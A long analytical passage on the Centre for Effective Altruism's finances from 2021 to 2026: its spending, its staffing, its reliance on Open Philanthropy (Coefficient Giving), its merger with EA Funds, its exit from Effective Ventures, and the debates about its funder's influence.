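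Sempere illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose CEA had $15 million of valuable projects and $20 million of cruft, and Open Philanthropy cut its funding from $35 million to $30 million to make it drop some of the cruft. CEA could keep all the cruft by threatening to cut something valuable instead, then asking other donors for $5 million to save it. This is called the Washington Monument strategy, after the idea that a government agency facing cuts will threaten to close its most popular attraction first. Sempere did not think CEA was doing this deliberately, but he thought that managers found it hard to lay people off and that donors would produce the same result by filling the gap.

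His main example was the EA Forum. He valued the site, but thought a $2 million online team added very little compared with a smaller one, and might do harm. He also objected to how CEA had made its case. West had compared the cost of producing the Forum's digests with a similar grant from EA Funds, but by Sempere's calculation that work cost about $11,000 a year, so the comparison was little help in judging whether the other $2 million was well spent.

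West answered that existing donors would probably keep covering much of the Forum's cost, so new donations would mostly pay for other things. People who disliked the Forum could also tell CEA they wanted to support something else. But this doesn't address Sempere's broader argument. If existing donors pay for a weak project and new donors pay for a good one, the new donors still help CEA afford both.

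Sempere said he would change his mind if CEA's staff or budget were no larger than before FTX. CEA replied that its spending had fallen by about $5 million since 2022 while its core staff had stayed at 37. It said it had mostly cut the cost of events and had no plans to replace several people who had left the online team. Until a new chief executive arrived, it was avoiding changes that would be hard to reverse. Sempere then asked for the 2021 figures, which supported him. CEA was spending more than three times as much as in 2021 and had about 50% more staff.

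CEA's reply did show that layoffs mattered less than Sempere had assumed. Staff were such a small part of its spending that even large layoffs would have saved much less than cheaper conferences.

### Cheaper events and more staff

CEA followed this approach under its new chief executive, Zach Robinson. In 2024 it hired more than 20 people while cutting its total spending. Most of the savings came from events, especially EA Global, and CEA hired one of the new employees partly to reduce event costs. Staff costs rose from 21% to 28% of spending, which means they grew only slightly in dollars, from about $5.3 million to between $5.4 million and $5.7 million. All other spending fell by $5 million to $6 million.

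The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said it had grown too fast for its staff. Between 2021 and 2023 its spending rose by 264% but its headcount by only about 40%, leaving too few people to improve its programmes or control their costs. CEA was partly admitting that it had spent its new money inefficiently, but its solution was to hire people, whereas Sempere had wanted it to let people go.

The results partly support Sempere. CEA said that fewer people used its programmes in 2023 and 2024, but the declines were modest compared with the cuts. In 2025 engagement grew by 20% to 25% with almost no increase in like-for-like spending, and EA Global had its largest event ever and its lowest cost per attendee in four years. CEA could evidently have run its conferences for less in 2022 and 2023. However, these figures measure how many people took part and are weak evidence of how much good the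 programmes did. They also don't settle the argument about the Forum, since the savings came mainly from events.

CEA's costs are likely to rise again. EA Funds and Trajan House added $1.3 million in 2025, but CEA had them for only five or six months of that year. It also planned to increase its headcount significantly in 2026.

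## Reliance on one funder and the search for others, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 CEA had enough money, counting reserves and promised grants, to last until the following June. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is fundraising, and funding constrained* (2023), a short appeal on its website, it told the public that it expected to be $3.6 million short in 2024. West showed the calculation in a longer version on the EA Forum:

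| 2024 forecast | $ million |
|---|---|
| Budget | 28.2 |
| Open Philanthropy's capacity-building program, at 80% of the budget | 22.6 |
| Other established donors | About 2 |
| Funding gap | 3.6 |

Most of these figures were guesses. West thought there was an 80% chance that the budget would be between $28.2 million and $32.2 million, and used the low end to calculate the gap. Using the high end gives a gap of $4.4 million. Open Philanthropy had not yet promised anything for 2024, though West was about 80% confident that it would give roughly as much as it had given in 2023.

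CEA spent $8 million to $9 million less than this budget in 2024, more than twice the $3.6 million gap. If it had underspent by a fifth, as it did in 2023, it would have spent $22.6 million, the amount it expected from Open Philanthropy alone. CEA may have cut some of its spending in response to the shortage, but donors had good reason to treat the gap as a rough figure.

West said extra money could fund, for example, an organiser in Boston, for up to $110,000, and $295,000 a year in travel grants for conferences. Together, these two examples come to about a ninth of the gap.

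West had written that recent years seemed to have proved the community's value, and one reader was angry that he had said this without mentioning FTX. West replied that he struggled to think of many donors CEA dealt with who had stopped considering it worth funding because of FTX. He said some already accepted the case for CEA and others never had. If he was right, CEA had lost few existing donors because of the scandal, but the sceptics would be hard to win over.

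### The "fair share" rule

According to West, Open Philanthropy's program tried not to pay more than its "fair share" of the funding for organisations like CEA. In 2023 that share was 80%. He understood that the program had not set the share for later years, which would depend on how much other money was available for building up work on catastrophic risks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had planned to stay below 50%.

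West's forecast applied the 80% to what CEA planned to spend, and CEA then had to find the rest or do less. The rule can't have been a strict limit, because if other donors gave only $2 million, Open Philanthropy could have given just $8 million, for a total budget of $10 million.

### Grants since November 2023

Open Philanthropy made these awards for CEA's work, through the two EV charities:

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Charity |
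|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $3,342,240 | General support | UK |
| November 2023 | $3,406,887 | General support | US |
| May 2024 | $23,153,562 | General support | UK |
| May 2024 | $990,000 | Leaving EV | US |
| July 2024 | $460,000 | Leaving EV | UK |
| September 2024 | $322,536 (£240,000) | Groups team | UK |
| Total | $31,675,225 | | |

The amounts are the latest available, and some have changed a lot. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy listed what appears to be the May 2024 grant at $8,951,781. By April 2025 Good Ventures listed it at $23,153,562. Open Philanthropy had apparently added $14.2 million to an old grant instead of announcing a new one. Anyone who looked in late 2024 could have concluded that Open Philanthropy's support had fallen sharply.

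Open Philanthropy did not say how long this grant was meant to last. It is larger than CEA's 2024 spending, so it was probably meant to cover more than a year, but its share of any year's budget can't be calculated reliably. In 2024, Robinson said only that the capacity-building program provided the majority of CEA's funding.

Grants from 2025 and 2026 are harder to trace. In November 2025, the newest entry on Open Philanthropy's list of grants to CEA was the September 2024 grant. But the list omits the November 2023 grants and the money for leaving EV, and Open Philanthropy had already shown that it might enlarge an existing grant. The lack of newer entries is therefore weak evidence that it had stopped giving.

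### How the funder influences CEA

West said that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy had never asked CEA to stop an activity because it wasn't focused enough on catastrophic risks. But it had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and in practice CEA would not do them unless it found other money. Because Open Philanthropy provided 80% of CEA's budget, these decisions could shape CEA's work.

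Robinson later described similar limits. He did not think CEA had to share all its funders' priorities, but he would probably feel it was wrong to spend this program's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also had to show progress on measures its funders cared about if it wanted more money.

One forum user compared CEA to a "Center for Medical Studies" that gets 80% of its money from people interested only in cardiology. The centre hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes one of its main conferences to the heart. The user argued that all of this is fine, but that the name is misleading and the centre shouldn't claim to speak for medicine.

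Another worried that the process could reinforce itself. In this scenario, CEA gives more attention to catastrophic risks because its funder cares about them, and other people in the movement then defer to CEA or drift away. Funders interested in poverty or animals see fewer people worth supporting and don't give, so CEA depends even more on the program it already relied on. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about incentives, and the effect has not been measured.

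A defender of Open Philanthropy suggested a simpler explanation, that recruiting people in rich countries may be a poor way to help the global poor, in which case Open Philanthropy's global health staff were right not to pay for it. The critic replied that a funder who valued effective altruism as a whole could support conferences open to every cause without first comparing the returns from each, but Open Philanthropy's program was not that kind of funder.

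### Criticism, staff and changes of mind

The conflict is more direct for the EA Forum, since people use it to criticise Open Philanthropy. West knew of no case in which a donor had pressed CEA to remove a critical post. But he found it uncomfortable to ask an organisation to be the main funder of a site where people criticise it, and he particularly wanted the Forum to have a range of donors. Sempere answered that the site could host criticism just as well for $500,000 a year as for $2 million. A cheaper Forum would also be easier to fund without Open Philanthropy.

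Some staff have worked for both CEA and Open Philanthropy. Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer, was previously director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy, as Caleb, Zach and Oscar noted in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025). That is a fairly ordinary move in a small field, and she runs CEA's operations, so her previous job is weak evidence about who sets CEA's priorities.

There is clearer evidence of the risk that a funder may change its mind. In June 2024, Berger (2024) announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and had dropped its plans to expand into new causes. CEA evidently kept its funding, since Open Philanthropy added the $14.2 million to its grant within the next ten months. But the decision came from the foundation that supplies the money, so CEA could satisfy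 the program's staff and still lose funding if Tuna and Moskovitz change their minds.

### Would a few more donors help?

West told readers who disagreed with the major donors' priorities that they might want to give to CEA to keep its funding diverse, though he hesitated to press the argument. One commenter calculated that Open Philanthropy would supply $22.6 million of $24.6 million, or 92%, if the appeal raised nothing, and 80% if it filled the whole gap. The commenter thought neither conflicts of interest nor the funder's influence would change much within that range.

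The commenter thinks the benefits of other funding grow roughly exponentially until that funding reaches about half of the budget. At that point an organisation could conceivably survive without its main funder, though much reduced. For CEA, half of 2025 spending would be $10.9 million a year, more than five times what West expected from established donors other than Open Philanthropy. Some of those donors also care mainly about catastrophic risks, so their money does little to balance CEA's priorities.

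A donor who mainly wanted to support other causes had better uses for the money. Another reader pointed out that $3.6 million was about enough to pay for all of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, and Probably Good, a careers adviser, plus half of Giving What We Can. That comparison somewhat overstates the case for the alternatives. As a third reader noted, those groups would probably meet most of their core needs anyway, so it is fairer to compare what each would do with extra money.

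West more or less agreed with the first commenter, and said people should mostly give because they wanted things like the Boston organiser. This was sensible advice for an individual donor, but it doesn't make CEA's dependence on Open Philanthropy harmless, because the commenter's argument was that CEA already relied on it too heavily for modest gifts to change that. One supporter hoped for donors who would give CEA feedback and a different view from Open Philanthropy's. Such a donor might have some influence even with a small share of the budget.

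### Open Philanthropy's global health money

A different proposal was for CEA to get 50% of its money from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team and 35% from its global health team. This would bring CEA's incentives closer to the range of causes in the movement. But Open Philanthropy's total share would rise to 85%, leaving CEA slightly more exposed to any change of mind at Good Ventures.

West said CEA had already asked for and received money from the global health side's effective altruism program, most recently for a summit on effective giving. CEA had more success with the catastrophic-risk team because, as he understood it, that team was willing to pay more for talent. This fits Zabel's view that longtermist work was short of people rather than money. A global health funder can always buy more bed nets, so it has less reason to pay for conferences that might produce recruits.

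The person who had made the proposal was glad CEA had asked, but found it strange that this difference between two teams at one grantmaker had so much influence on the incentives of the movement's main community-building organisation.

### The principles-first decision

When CEA was looking for a new chief executive, its board was open to other strategies. Under Robinson, CEA chose not to become an AI organisation or reorganise around any other cause. He wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (August 2024) that CEA would sometimes prioritise between causes, but that work on particular causes would not be its main focus. The principles include impartiality, awareness of trade-offs and attention to how many people or animals a problem affects. His chief of staff said in 2025 that the approach had not changed.

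This is some evidence of independence, because an organisation trying only to please a program concerned with AI and pandemics might have focused solely on those two causes. However, CEA didn't have to give up the program's money to make this choice, since Coefficient Giving still supports the wider movement as a way to reduce catastrophic risks.

Robinson also gave qualified support to letting CEA's staff, its funders and people who had thought hard about priorities influence how it weighed causes, but he rejected the idea that CEA should simply adopt the community's views. Some forum users replied that CEA's influence came partly from acting for that community, and one said the principles were too vague to predict anything CEA would do. A better test would be whether CEA started something substantial that its main funder had refused to fund.

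### Raising money for others

By March 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had made diversifying funding part of its strategy. It wrote that the movement was lucky to have Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, but that "single points of failure pose huge risks" to the community and its organisations. It admitted that groups like itself had often failed to learn fundraising because they could go to Open Philanthropy or FTX. CEA had little fundraising experience and would have to build a team almost from nothing.

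In its strategy, CEA made bringing more money into the movement one of its main goals and separately listed diversifying its own income as an internal task. Most of the results so far concern the movement's funding.

At 11 conferences in 2024, for example, people made 203 pledges to give to effective charities. Giving What We Can expected these to bring in $9.8 million over the donors' lifetimes. For 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism reported 151 full pledges and 205 trial pledges, which it valued at $2.6 million. The $2.6 million includes only giving that would not have happened anyway, which probably explains much of the difference. In both years the pledges were for charities that do good directly and did not fund the conferences.

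The merger with EA Funds in July 2025 had much the same effect. Caleb and colleagues promised that each fund would use the money it raised only for its own grants, and that EA Funds would not make grants to cover CEA's running costs. Open Philanthropy paid EA Funds' running costs but did not fund its grants, and Caleb and colleagues expected it to keep paying those costs through its funding of CEA. The one exception was that people could give specifically towards the cost of running EA Funds, which would cover part of CEA's expenses. The Animal Welfare Fund had already had some success raising money this way.

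That fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism. This money shouldn't be counted toward CEA's own operating costs. CEA planned to hire a partnerships director and more fundraisers in 2026, and said that a key part of their work would be raising money through EA Funds rather than for CEA's own costs.

The merger also removed an independent alternative for CEA's potential donors. In 2023 West had guessed that EA Funds, especially its Infrastructure Fund, was the most comparable place for them to give. Donors can still restrict a gift to that fund, but CEA now reviews its grants and employs the people who run it. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that this might make it harder for projects competing with CEA to get funding, and that they couldn't entirely rule out bias. They thought a stable home for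 EA Funds was worth that risk. EA Funds had an eight-figure turnover but only two full-time employees, and had relied heavily on EV to handle its complicated international grants.

### Leaving Effective Ventures

CEA and EA Funds merged on 1 July 2025. They had planned to leave EV the same day but stayed. In February 2026, CEA was the last project left in EV and said it now aimed to leave in early to mid-2026. It had already missed one date, so the plan alone is not evidence that it left on time.

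The new structure would need one chief executive instead of EV's two, and CEA expected it to suit an independent organisation better. The change would not make CEA financially independent. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, helped pay for the separation from EV with two grants totalling $1.45 million.

In the same report, CEA published its spending for 2025 but not its income, and it gave no budget or expected income for 2026. Outsiders therefore could not tell who would pay for the staff it planned to add.

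### AI wealth and the criticism from Jacobin

New money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public. It covered all American giving, so it can't be used to estimate how much CEA would receive.

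Coefficient Giving also expects more money from Good Ventures, its present funder. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, wrote that giving by Good Ventures and others to the kinds of global health programs that GiveWell recommends would probably grow significantly. A richer Good Ventures could easily afford to fund CEA, but this would not diversify CEA's income. Donors from AI companies would diversify it, but if most of them care about AI risk, they would add to the emphasis on it that CEA's critics already dislike. Their ability to give would also depend on the price of AI shares.

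Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026) argues that much of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money supports a self-selecting community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million was for long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million was for global health and development.

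The word "increasingly" now looks less accurate. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving had raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, more than all the 2025 grants in Jacobin's count. A week after the article appeared, Coefficient Giving committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028.

The complaint fits CEA better than the funder as a whole, because CEA exists to support people in the movement, and most of its money comes from a grantmaker close to it. CEA responds that those people go on to do useful work. In his appeal, West cited two surveys. In a 2020 survey of people doing longtermist work, CEA was among the most important influences. In a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users, 64% said the EA Forum had influenced their career plans, and 44% said EA Global had. Open Philanthropy ran the first survey, and 80,000 Hours, then a sister project of CEA, ran the second.
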